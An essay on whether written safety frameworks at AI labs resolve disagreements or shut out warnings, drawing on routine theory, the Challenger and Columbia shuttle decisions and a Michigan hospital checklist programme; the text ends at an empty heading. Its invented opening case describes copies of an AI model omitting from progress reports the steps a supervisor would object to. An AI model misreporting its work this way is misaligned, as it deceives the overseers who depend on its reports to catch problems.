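# Do formal safety rules inside AI labs settle disputes or suppress dissent?

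## What written safety rules do to a disagreement

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as labs, repeatedly have to decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release, and their staff often disagree. Since 2023 the larger labs have handled many of these disagreements through a safety framework, a published document that lists the AI risks the company tests for, the safeguards those risks require and the people who decide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such rules can settle a disagreement on its merits, but they can also keep a warning from being considered if it does not fit the rules.

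In an invented case, a lab plans to release a model on Friday. Ruth, a researcher who has spent three weeks reading records of the model at work, says it is unsafe. Her concern is that when several copies of it share a long task, their progress reports tend to omit the steps a human supervisor would most likely object to. She has eleven examples but cannot produce the behaviour on demand. Anders, who runs the lab's tests, correctly answers that the model passed all of them. The tests cover help with biological weapons, hacking and a few other dangers, but none involves several copies reporting to a supervisor.

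A framework is built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, written down in advance, that trigger a required response. One threshold might require the company to put certain protections in place before releasing a model that can give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The rest of the document describes the tests that show whether a model has reached a threshold, the safeguards (security against theft of the model, filters against misuse), the executives or committees who make the decision, and the channels through which staff can report a problem. The model has not crossed a threshold, so the framework does not require anyone to act on Ruth's eleven examples, and she has to persuade people instead.

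### The case for written rules

Without a framework, Ruth would probably be worse off, because she would be one employee asking senior managers to give up a launch date with only her own judgement to point to. A threshold lets a junior employee hold up a launch by reporting a test result, without having to accuse anyone of recklessness. Executives who set the limit before they know which model it will affect also cannot easily argue, in the week of a launch, that they always meant it to be higher. They can rewrite a published rule, but outsiders can see the change. Rules also end arguments that would otherwise recur, since somebody at a large lab will object to almost every release. A company that reopened the whole question of AI risk each time would either release nothing or, more likely, learn to ignore the objectors.

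Organisation theorists have long made a similar case for routines in general. Feldman, Pentland and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, trace it to the social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1947 that routines develop because they save time and attention. Simon and James March later described a routine as a fixed response to a defined stimulus, which spares people the search for an answer, and a threshold fits that description. *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, a dissertation on bureaucracy, reports a further argument from the same field, that formal rules increase an organisation's legitimacy with the institutions around it. That legitimacy would help a lab that wants regulators and customers to believe its assurances.

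### Rules as a truce

In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that a routine is also a truce. The members of a firm have diverging interests, and, as Feldman and colleagues summarise the idea, a settled way of doing repetitive work keeps those interests from turning into conflict. People can disagree about the underlying question as long as they agree on a procedure. Such a procedure can let the people in a lab who want to ship products work for years alongside the people who fear what the products might do. The product teams accept a delay when a model is over the safety threshold, and the safety teams accept its release when it is under.

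A safety framework is partly a settlement about whose judgement prevails, though this is easy to overlook because the document looks like a measuring instrument. Mangolte (2000), in *Organisational learning and the organisational link*, compared the main theories of routines and found that writers who put most weight on the organisation as a processor of information tend to play down its politics. People have reasons to protect a settlement, and *Truce Breaking and Remaking*, a study of chief executives who change routines, gives two. The routine fits a shared view of what people should do, and it resolves conflicts over what earns a reward or a penalty. Anyone who reopens it risks a conflict that nobody can manage. Ruth's colleagues may therefore resist her for reasons that have nothing to do with her evidence.

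*When Truces Collapse* (Zbaracki and Bergen, 2010) describes how such a settlement failed at a manufacturing firm. The routine for minor price changes allowed the sales and marketing groups to keep different interpretations of the market. Major price changes exposed the hidden conflict over information and interests. *The Anatomy of a Price Cut* (Zbaracki, Levy and Bergen, 2007) describes one such fight in detail, drawing on two years of fieldwork, interviews with 27 people and company records.

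The firm, a billion-dollar maker of parts and equipment for maintaining machinery, had opened new plants that lowered the variable cost of one product line by 30 percent. Everyone agreed that the line's prices should fall, but they disagreed about which prices to cut. Marketing, which set the published list prices and studied the end customers, wanted to cut list prices by nearly a third so that the whole market would notice. The sales force, which bargained with distributors one at a time, wanted selective discounts. Each side predicted that distributors would pocket the other side's price cut instead of passing it on. At one point, an analyst thought the two sides were about to throw punches. Each position made sense given the facts its holders dealt with every day but left out most of what the other group knew.

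The firm had no data that could settle the matter, and Zbaracki and colleagues point out that calling for more analysis might only have shifted the quarrel to how to do the analysis. The pricing team recommended cutting list prices, largely because it had more marketing people than sales people. The vice-president who had set up the team grudgingly accepted the recommendation, and the firm lowered its list prices by about 25 percent.

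This evidence comes from one firm and concerns prices, not safety. A lab's position is harder in two ways. Sales and marketing were established departments that senior managers listened to, whereas a warning in a lab may come from one person. A firm that misjudges a price can also usually correct it the next year, but a lab that releases a dangerous model may not be able to undo the mistake. One finding still seems to apply to labs. The routines that made thousands of small pricing decisions manageable became a central source of rigidity once the firm faced a large one. If safety frameworks behave the same way, they will work best on models that resemble the last few and worst on new kinds of hazard. Ruth's warning would be among the harder ones to handle, because a lab that accepted it would have to reconsider what its tests are for and who chooses them.

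*Artefacts and the dynamics of truces in organizational routines*, by Wiedemann, Wiegmann and Weber, treats truces as temporary settlements and notes that people may use a routine's artefacts, such as its paperwork, to coordinate their work or to serve their own interests. Anders's table of passed tests gives everyone the same information about the model, but he can also use it to end a meeting that Ruth would like to continue.

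### Two models of a rule, and the cost in attention

How far Ruth gets depends partly on what people at the lab take a rule to be. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models in it. In the top-down model, rules are static, comprehensive limits on freedom of choice. The organisation imposes them on the people who do the work, and violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the bottom-up model, rules are working knowledge. The people who do the job are the experts, and they build up the rules locally and keep revising them. Competence is largely knowing how to adapt a rule to real situations.

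A lab that holds the top-down view has little to discuss with Ruth, since the model complied. On the bottom-up view, the lab would use her eleven examples to write its next test, and Anders should be the first to want them because he knows the current tests best.

Some evidence counts against relying on the top-down model alone. After a disaster, organisations usually tighten their rules, assuming that the rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong. Mascini examined why staff at a coke factory, a plant that turns coal into fuel for steelmaking, said they broke rules, and their reasons cast doubt on that assumption. Mascini also argues that knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge blame fairly. The same caution applies to dissent, because after an accident the person whose objection managers ignored looks far-sighted, and few people count the objectors who were mistaken.

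Letting staff adapt the rules is also risky. Through a series of reasonable steps, they may come to accept as normal a condition they first treated as a fault, which safety researchers call normalization of deviance. Hale and Borys therefore draw on both models in a follow-up paper, which treats monitoring and adapting rules as central to managing them. In a lab, that would mean giving someone the job of noticing where the framework no longer fits the AI models, and the authority to act on it.

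Even a well-maintained rule takes attention away from other things. Heimer (2008), in *Thinking about how to avoid thought*, studied the use of rules in five HIV clinics, starting from the premise that people and organisations have limited attention. Much regulation consists of ways to make staff attend to the right things. The clinics used forms, training sessions and meetings, among other things, and created new occupations whose members took over part of the thinking. But outsiders who demand attention for one thing often do not understand what their demand will displace. The clinic staff argued about whether treatment, research or administration had the strongest moral claim, and Heimer saw this as also an argument about who has the right to decide what is important.

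A lab's framework relies on much the same devices. The test report is a form, and the people who run the tests belong to a new occupation. Once a lab has a team whose job is to look for dangers, an engineer who notices something odd may well assume that the team has it covered, while the team spends its weeks on the dangers listed in the framework. An unlisted danger, such as the way copies of a model report to a supervisor, is then no one's job to examine, even though nobody was told to ignore it. This is an inference from clinics to labs, but it assumes only that attention is scarce, as it certainly is in the weeks before a release.

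Formal reviews can still bring up matters that nobody planned to discuss. In *Performing Regulation*, Heimer and Gazley (2012) found that staff at HIV clinics prepared for inspections as performances of compliance, but when people improvised, inspectors and staff sometimes began working out details together. A release review that sets aside half an hour for staff to raise whatever worries them might help Ruth as much as another page of rules would.

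### Four outcomes and four routes of exclusion

Under a written rule, a dispute such as Ruth's can end in four ways. The lab can decide it *on the evidence*, with someone in authority comparing the eleven examples with the test results, perhaps ordering a new experiment, and giving reasons. The lab can decide it *by rank*, either through an executive's order or, as happened with the pricing team, through a committee whose membership largely determined the result. It can *postpone* the question by sending it for further study. Or it can *exclude* the warning, so that the people who decide on the release never consider it.

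It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. A committee with a built-in majority may sincerely say that it decided on the evidence. Postponing the decision is reasonable if the release waits for the study, but if the model ships on Friday and the study begins on Monday, the lab has in effect decided against Ruth. A decision by rank is not always an abuse, because sometimes, as at the manufacturer, the evidence doesn't settle the question and somebody has to choose. Ruth might accept losing to a person who had understood her argument and would take responsibility for the choice.

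Exclusion is the hardest outcome to see, because it can happen without anyone overruling Ruth or meaning to silence her. One cause is the *standard of evidence*. If the release committee considers only results that a second team has reproduced, her examples will never reach it. Experienced staff often have hunches, notice patterns and make informal observations that nobody can yet state as hard data. People who study hospitals call this soft intelligence. Labs have good reason to ask for stronger evidence, since hunches are often wrong and a lab where any hunch could stop a release would release very little. But a new hazard may well appear first as a hunch.

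The *burden of proof* determines who must show what before a decision changes. Suppose everyone in the room has read Ruth's examples and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she has found a serious fault. That isn't enough to show that the model is unsafe, but it is too much doubt to call the model safe. The release therefore goes ahead if the rule allows release unless someone shows that the model is unsafe, but waits if the rule requires someone to show that it is safe first. Everyone agrees about the evidence, so the outcome depends on a rule that somebody wrote months earlier, perhaps without much thought about a case like hers.

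A warning may also fall outside the rule's scope. The drafters of a framework list the dangers they can foresee, so existing rules do not name a novel risk, measure it or assign it to anyone. Ruth could prove such a risk with flawless evidence and still change nothing, because no threshold covers it.

The *channel* for reports may lead straight to the manager who wants to release the model on Friday, or it may accept only reports of noncompliance with the company's own rules. Ruth has no such report to file, because the lab has followed its framework to the letter and her complaint is that the framework misses something.

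A warning can face several of these obstacles at once, and removing one may leave the others in place. If the lab added the behaviour of cooperating copies to its list of dangers but still required a result that a second team could reproduce, the committee would still not look at Ruth's eleven examples.

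## NASA: the Challenger and Columbia decisions

NASA, the US space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and seven astronauts died each time. Before each accident, engineers raised a concern about the hazard that later destroyed the shuttle, and managers handled that concern under elaborate written procedures. Investigators later questioned most of the people involved, so it is possible to trace each warning almost hour by hour to the point where it went no further.

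### The O-ring joint and its rating

Two solid-fuel boosters helped launch the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built them in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber rings at every joint, called O-rings, had to keep the burning gas inside. Putty shielded the rings from the heat. The secondary ring was meant to seal the joint if the primary ring did not.

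Thiokol found a fault in this design in 1977, more than three years before the first shuttle flew. In a pressure test, the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of pressing together as the designers had expected. The gap could leave the secondary ring with nothing to seal against. Marshall engineers objected in writing, and in a 1979 memo they called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". Investigators found no reply to the memo, according to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). Cold made the fault worse by stiffening the rubber rings, which were then slower to follow the metal as it moved. In Thiokol's 1985 tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the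 engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

NASA rated parts by what would happen if they failed. In 1980 it put the joint in category 1R, for parts that had a backup but whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Marshall's managers later accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the pressure had risen, and in December 1982 they moved the joint to category 1, for parts with no reliable backup. The shuttle programme required a backup, so the shuttle needed a waiver, a formal exception, to fly. Headquarters signed the waiver in March 1983, about a week before the next launch.

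The new rating changed few minds. Officials who had handled the waiver told the Commission that they still expected the secondary ring to work in all but the worst cases, and some documents at Marshall and Thiokol carried the old rating long afterwards. NASA also required a written rationale for keeping any part with the new rating. The US National Academies audited the system after the accident and concluded that these rationales served to justify existing designs. The auditors saw little effort to find ways to remove the hazards.

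### Flight reviews and waivers

Before each launch, the shuttle went through a four-level Flight Readiness Review. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at Marshall and the other NASA centres reviewed the certificates at Level III, and the programme manager in Houston did so at Level II. About two weeks before launch, the head of space flight at headquarters chaired the Level I review. Senior officials encouraged people to report new problems right up to launch, but they depended on the Level III managers to decide what was worth reporting.

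Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they worked out how much damage a ring could survive and continued the shuttle flights.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inch deep | Marshall did not report it at the next Level I review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in one field joint (a joint between segments) and one nozzle joint | Level I approved the next flight, accepting some erosion |
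| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas passed the primary ring in two field joints and heated one secondary ring | Level I accepted the risk |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inch; the secondary ring eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |

In 1984, engineers reasoned that O-ring erosion was acceptable because gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inch missing, a margin of about 5 percent. Erosion on Flight 51-B then far exceeded the predicted maximum, because the calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal.

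Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the launch constraint that followed required managers to present the latest damage at each review and show that it was still within their experience, but did not ban flights. Mulloy had imposed the constraint and could also waive it, and he waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to Level II, but the officials at Levels I and II told the Commission that they had not known of this one.

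NASA then failed to keep track of the O-ring problem. In December 1985 Marshall's director of engineering wanted old items closed, and Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote a memo proposing to close the O-ring problem although the repair was unfinished. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy and a colleague said that they had rejected the proposal, but the staff who kept the records marked the problem closed anyway, five days before the launch. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II programme manager, later went through the files and found that Marshall had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody had logged it in the system that would have brought it to his office.

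One safety check added to the damage. After assembling a joint, technicians forced air between the rings to test the seal, and Thiokol raised the pressure so that the putty could not hide a leaking ring. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after the first increase and to 88 percent after the next. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew this, but kept the higher pressure to make sure each joint passed its test.

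### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected about 22°F overnight at the Florida launch site and about 26°F at the planned launch time. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, gathered a group of engineers that afternoon. They were adamant that these temperatures were far below the range they had tested or flown in. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, told them to prepare charts and recommend a launch temperature. He wanted this to be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

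Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of the shuttle office at Marshall, came away from the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., believing that Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he thought Aldrich should know. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, had heard only questions that needed looking into, and he did not call Aldrich.

The main conference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that cold would harden the O-rings and thicken the grease around them. The primary ring would then seal more slowly, perhaps so slowly that the secondary ring could no longer take over. Boisjoly compared using a cold ring to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The main evidence was flight 51-C, the coldest so far, after which Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings. Thiokol's vice-president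 for engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F, the temperature of flight 51-C, or warmer.

NASA's side asked Boisjoly to quantify the concern. He could not, although he and a colleague had been trying to get data on the rings' resilience since October. He could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly, whose evidence was almost purely soft intelligence, replied that the soot from the colder flight had been far worse, as he knew from inspecting the parts himself.

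Mulloy raised two objections. The first was that nothing in the charts changed the reasoning under which NASA was already flying, which since 1982 had allowed for only one working ring. The second was that none of NASA's launch commit criteria, the written conditions for going ahead, concerned the temperature of the joints. Thiokol was in effect proposing a new criterion the night before a launch, after 24 flights under the existing ones, and with a limit of 53°F the shuttle might not fly until April. This second objection has some merit, since one purpose of written criteria is to stop people from inventing new ones under pressure. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

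Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when nobody seemed to be listening. The managers gave weight to a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it, well over twice the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

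At about 11 p.m. one of the four, Joe Kilminster, read the new recommendation to NASA. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke. Boisjoly later testified that managers had a right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he felt he had done all he could.

Lund explained the reversal to the Commission by saying that in every earlier review, Thiokol had to show that the booster was ready to fly. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", Lund said of that evening, and the company had no such proof. Lund did not notice the change until days later. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that proof was impossible anyway. Five of the six field joints held the next morning, so an engineer who claimed to prove that all six would fail would have been wrong.

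Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. on 28 January, with the joints at an estimated 31°F. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

### Why the dispute stopped at Level III

Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich, the programme manager, at about 11:30 that night. They told him that heavy seas were driving back the ships that would recover the boosters and their parachutes. This had to be discussed because the launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area, though only as an advisory matter. They did not mention the argument about the O-rings, which concerned a risk to the crew. Mulloy explained to the Rogers Commission that the launch broke no criterion and needed no waiver, so the dispute was a Level III issue that Level III had resolved.

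On the morning of the launch, inspectors checking the pad for ice measured about 8°F near the base of the right-hand booster. They did not report the reading because no launch criterion covered surface temperatures. James Thomas, the launch director, later testified that if he had known of a 53°F limit, he would not have launched below it.

The booster motor had a specified temperature range of 40°F to 90°F, and McDonald asked how NASA could accept a launch below it. Mulloy replied that the range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because that much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even in several hours of extreme cold. On Mulloy's reading, the launch complied with the specification no matter how cold the rubber seals were.

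William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at about 5 a.m. that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the parties had settled it. He did not pass this on, because he was outside the reporting line for launches. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had a separate worry about ice on the pad, though ice did not cause the accident. Its representative told NASA that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's managers did not take this as a refusal, and the Commission agreed that it was ambiguous. But the Commission also wrote that NASA again seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe.

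### Misconduct, pressure or obedience to the rules

The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on managers. It criticised a tendency at the Marshall center to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, and found that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers "in order to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the center, the Commission's view was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The Commission also devoted a chapter to pressure on the system. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and was planning for 24 a year by 1990.

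The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. In the committee's view, the underlying problem was that senior people at NASA and Thiokol had enough information but made poor technical decisions for several years. It agreed that the launch schedule had created pressure, but did not accept poor communication or faulty procedures as the root cause. Testimony about pressure on the night before the launch is mixed. Boisjoly felt it strongly, while Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him.

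The sociologist Diane Vaughan gives the best-known alternative account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that managers largely followed the safety rules and that the disaster grew out of their conformity. She rejected the view that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her book is the main subject of *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review of the case by the consultancy Aerossurance.

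NASA repeatedly went through a cycle that Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. A flight came back with unexpected damage, and the engineers formally recognised a higher risk. They analysed the damage, found a reason to think it tolerable, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, and everyone came to expect the damage. The next, slightly worse result then seemed close to normal, although it was far from the original design. Feynman had made a similar point more bluntly when he compared the successive launches to Russian roulette.

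A second concept, structural secrecy, explains why people elsewhere in NASA did not step in. Vaughan meant that an organisation's ordinary structure, with its specialised jobs, separate offices and summaries for busy superiors, can keep people from knowing what others know even when nobody is hiding anything. After flight 51-C, for example, the 18-page Marshall-level briefing on the damage said that low temperature had made it more likely. The one-page version for Level I called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature.

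Much of the evidence supports Vaughan. People signed the waivers openly, and the engineers who later opposed the launch had helped build the case for flying. Boisjoly testified that one chart he showed that night also set out the rationale for continuing to fly, and McDonald had signed the letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. But the managers did not follow all the rules. Marshall failed to report the launch constraint to Level II as NASA required, and Aldrich testified that reviews of the joint in 1985 had bypassed his office, contrary to the documented reporting channels. The burden of proof is also hard to explain by conformity, because the written process required contractors to certify that their parts were ready, and no rule required Thiokol to show the opposite. Vaughan's account explains very well why a damaged joint seemed normal by January 1986, but it explains the last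 few hours less completely.

The disagreement matters because the two accounts call for different remedies. Stricter enforcement should help if managers broke the rules. It would help less if they mostly followed them, because an inspector could have approved nearly all of Challenger's file.

### What the flight data showed

In the teleconference, the participants argued about temperature by comparing flights on which O-rings had been damaged. There were seven such flights, counting only the field joints. The coldest had the most damage, but a flight at 75°F had two damaged rings, and the five at temperatures in between had one each. On a graph, these points formed a shallow U, which seemed to show that temperature did not matter. In a 1989 paper, whose introduction Cherry reprints in the teaching note *Challenger*, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley explained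 that people had mistakenly left out the flights without damage because they thought these contributed no information.

*Case study*, a worked example for statistics students, lists the 23 earlier flights with known results. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the field joints. Of the nineteen at 66°F or above, only three did. (The Rogers Commission counted twenty warm flights, apparently including one whose boosters sank.) If temperature had made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

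7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.004,

or about 1 in 250. Anyone at the teleconference with the full list of flights could have seen the pattern in a few minutes.

To estimate the risk at 31°F, however, one needs a model of how damage changes with temperature. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, published after the accident, used logistic regression, in which the logarithm of the odds of damage follows a straight line. For the leak-check pressure that technicians used on Challenger's field joints, the result was

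ln[p/(1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t,

where t is the joint temperature in °F and p is the probability that the primary ring in a given joint erodes. The formula gives about 1 percent at 75°F, 33 percent at 53°F and 95 percent at 31°F.

Erosion alone did not destroy a shuttle. Gas had passed the primary ring in 7 of the 24 earlier cases of erosion, or 29 percent. Multiplying this by the 0.95 probability of erosion at 31°F gives a probability of about 0.28, for each field joint, that the primary ring would erode and let gas through. The secondary ring might still hold, but none had ever failed in flight, so the analysts had to rely on engineering judgement to estimate the chance that it would fail too.

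Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, and that waiting for 60°F would have reduced the probability to about 2 percent.

Under the same rules, this analysis would certainly have refuted the claim that the data showed no temperature effect, but it might not have vindicated the engineers. The claim was weak even on the incomplete graph, and Cherry asks whether people would have read that graph correctly if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two. The estimate for 31°F was less secure. It extended a line 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest flight, and the National Academies put the probability of erosion between 50 and 100 percent. Mulloy could also have cited two laboratory tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, although neither used a real joint.

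A bigger difficulty is that nobody at NASA had set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. According to Dalal and colleagues, the key question was what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. At a risk of 13 percent, the shuttle survives about seven times in eight, so the figure does not prove that the booster will fail, which is what Lund believed he had to show. If Thiokol had been asked to show that the booster was safe, as was usual, the same figure would have ended the discussion.

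The analysis would probably still have stopped the launch, because the engineers did not need to persuade NASA as long as their own managers supported them. Hardy had already said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lund changed his position because he had no answer to Marshall's objections, and a graph of all the flights would have given him one.

The 2 percent figure for 60°F would have been awkward for everyone, including the engineers, who were willing to launch at 53°F, where the risk was presumably higher. The National Academies noted that about one in 50 solid rocket motors of a mature design failed catastrophically, and the shuttle used two on every flight. Given those numbers, the harder question was whether to fly with this joint at all. Ebeling had thought that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the seals, but he told the Commission that he had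 not said so to the right people.

### Columbia and the request for images

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. But debris had damaged Columbia on its first flight in 1981, and NASA then replaced more than 300 heat-resistant tiles, according to the 2003 report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB). Foam strikes continued, shuttles kept coming home, and managers came to see the damage as something to repair between flights, a drift similar to the one with the O-rings.

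Columbia was due to stay in orbit for more than two weeks, so there was time to find out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Launch footage had not shown the damage clearly, but the US military could photograph the shuttle in space. In its text, published by Spaceflight Now, the Board counted three separate requests for such images by engineers or managers, and at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage.

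The first request came the day after the launch, when the group that analysed the launch film approached Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had a top secret clearance and knew how to ask for military images. Hale agreed to look into it. The other two came on 21 January from the team of engineers assessing the damage. A manager at the contractor United Space Alliance telephoned one NASA manager on the team's behalf. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the team, emailed another, who worked in his engineering department. None of the three requests went through the mission's formal chain of command.

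On 22 January, managers made preliminary calls to the Defense Department about obtaining images. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this and tried to find out who had a "requirement" for them. The people she asked did not know of one, and her inquiries did not reach the engineers who wanted the images. NASA withdrew the request the same day. A NASA official then told the military that future requests should come through the proper channels.

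The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for images, but they were unsure what this meant and no one clearly defined it. As CAIB described their position, they wanted images to judge the damage but first had to use their assessment of the damage to show that they needed images. Rocha wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to colleagues, but did not send it. He later said he had not wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

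Without images, the team relied on a computer model called Crater, which NASA had calibrated with pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. On 24 January the engineers reported that they did not expect a danger to the crew, but they expressed reservations about the uncertainties. A manager's summary of the result for the Mission Management Team omitted most of these reservations. On 1 February, as Columbia re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the hole the foam had made, and the shuttle broke apart.

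CAIB found that managers had required engineers to prove that the situation was unsafe, when NASA normally demanded proof of safety. Its chapter on the accident's organisational causes also described managers and engineers who deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety". The Board was judging with hindsight. Ham and others believed that foam could not do serious harm, and doubted that anyone could repair the wing in orbit even if it had. But after the accident, NASA studied the question at the Board's request and concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis, though risky, might have been possible if the crew's predicament had become known early enough.

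Reversing the burden of proof was harder to defend for Columbia than for Challenger, because the Columbia engineers wanted only a photograph, while Thiokol's engineers had wanted to stop a launch, which would have cost money and possibly caused months of delay. Managers held the Columbia engineers' request for evidence to a standard that would have been demanding even for a decision to act on that evidence.

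### Which routes of exclusion each case shows

Mulloy and Hardy, who were directly responsible for the booster, listened to Challenger's engineers for more than two hours. The standard of evidence first worked against the engineers, because their strongest evidence was what Boisjoly had seen on the recovered parts. The burden of proof was then reversed, so incomplete data became an argument for launching, and four Thiokol managers decided the matter by rank. Because the rules set no criterion for joint temperature, Mulloy could treat the argument as closed at his level of the reporting chain, and the officials above him decided to launch without knowing that it had taken place.

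Passing the engineers' objections to top officials might have been enough to stop the launch. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers were opposed. Such statements are easy to make after a disaster, but these officials were less committed to the O-ring rationale than Mulloy was, and they could have delayed the launch by a few hours or days.

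For Columbia, the first obstacle was the channel. Managers judged the requests for images by whether they had come through the right office, and cancelled them without hearing the technical case. The engineers also needed the images to meet the burden of proof and standard of evidence for getting them. Scope mattered too, though less obviously than for Challenger. Debris was a known hazard with its own design rule, but after years of safe landings NASA had come to treat foam as a maintenance problem, which did not seem to justify asking the military for images. NASA has since created a formal Dissenting Opinion process, through which Rocha could have sent the email.

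## Hospitals: checklists, reporting systems and staff who speak up

The NASA inquiries each reconstructed one set of decisions in great detail. Hospitals repeat the same procedures thousands of times a year, so researchers can count what happens to patients when a rule changes. Some of the rules they have studied tell staff which steps to take and who may object when a colleague skips one, while others set up channels for reporting concerns. In Michigan's intensive care units, a written rule appears to have made it easier for nurses to stop doctors who skipped a step.

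### The Michigan intensive-care programme

Doctors often treat intensive-care patients through a central venous catheter, a tube that ends at or near the heart. Bacteria that get in along the tube can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cited an estimate of up to 28,000 such deaths a year in American intensive care units and reported on a programme to prevent them. The 103 units that supplied data had about 85 percent of Michigan's intensive-care beds.

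The programme promoted five steps that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended. Staff were to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Each unit put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, staff were to stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. *Improving ICU care*, a set of slides by Goeschel, one of the programme's leaders, lists this instruction as "Empower nurses to stop takeoff".

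Under the rule, a nurse only had to point out that the doctor had not put on a gown, which both of them could see. Without it, a nurse who objected would have been questioning the doctor's judgement, and the doctor would usually have won by rank. A mistaken objection delayed the doctor by only a few minutes. Nurses could intervene only over the steps on the list, whereas the stop-work authority that some industrial companies give their workers covers any operation a worker believes is unsafe.

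Before the programme, the units had a mean of 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Sixteen to eighteen months afterwards, the mean was 1.4. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months and stayed there, so at least half of the units reported no infections in each quarter. After adjusting for the size and type of hospital, Pronovost and colleagues estimated a 66 percent reduction.

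The programme probably did prevent infections, even though the study had no control group and nearly half of the units supplied no figures from before the programme. There was no control group because every team wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. The reduction was even larger among the 53 units that reported continuously from the start, and Pronovost and colleagues knew of no similar fall outside Michigan. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites a later randomised trial in another setting, in which hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

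### What the authority to stop a doctor contributed

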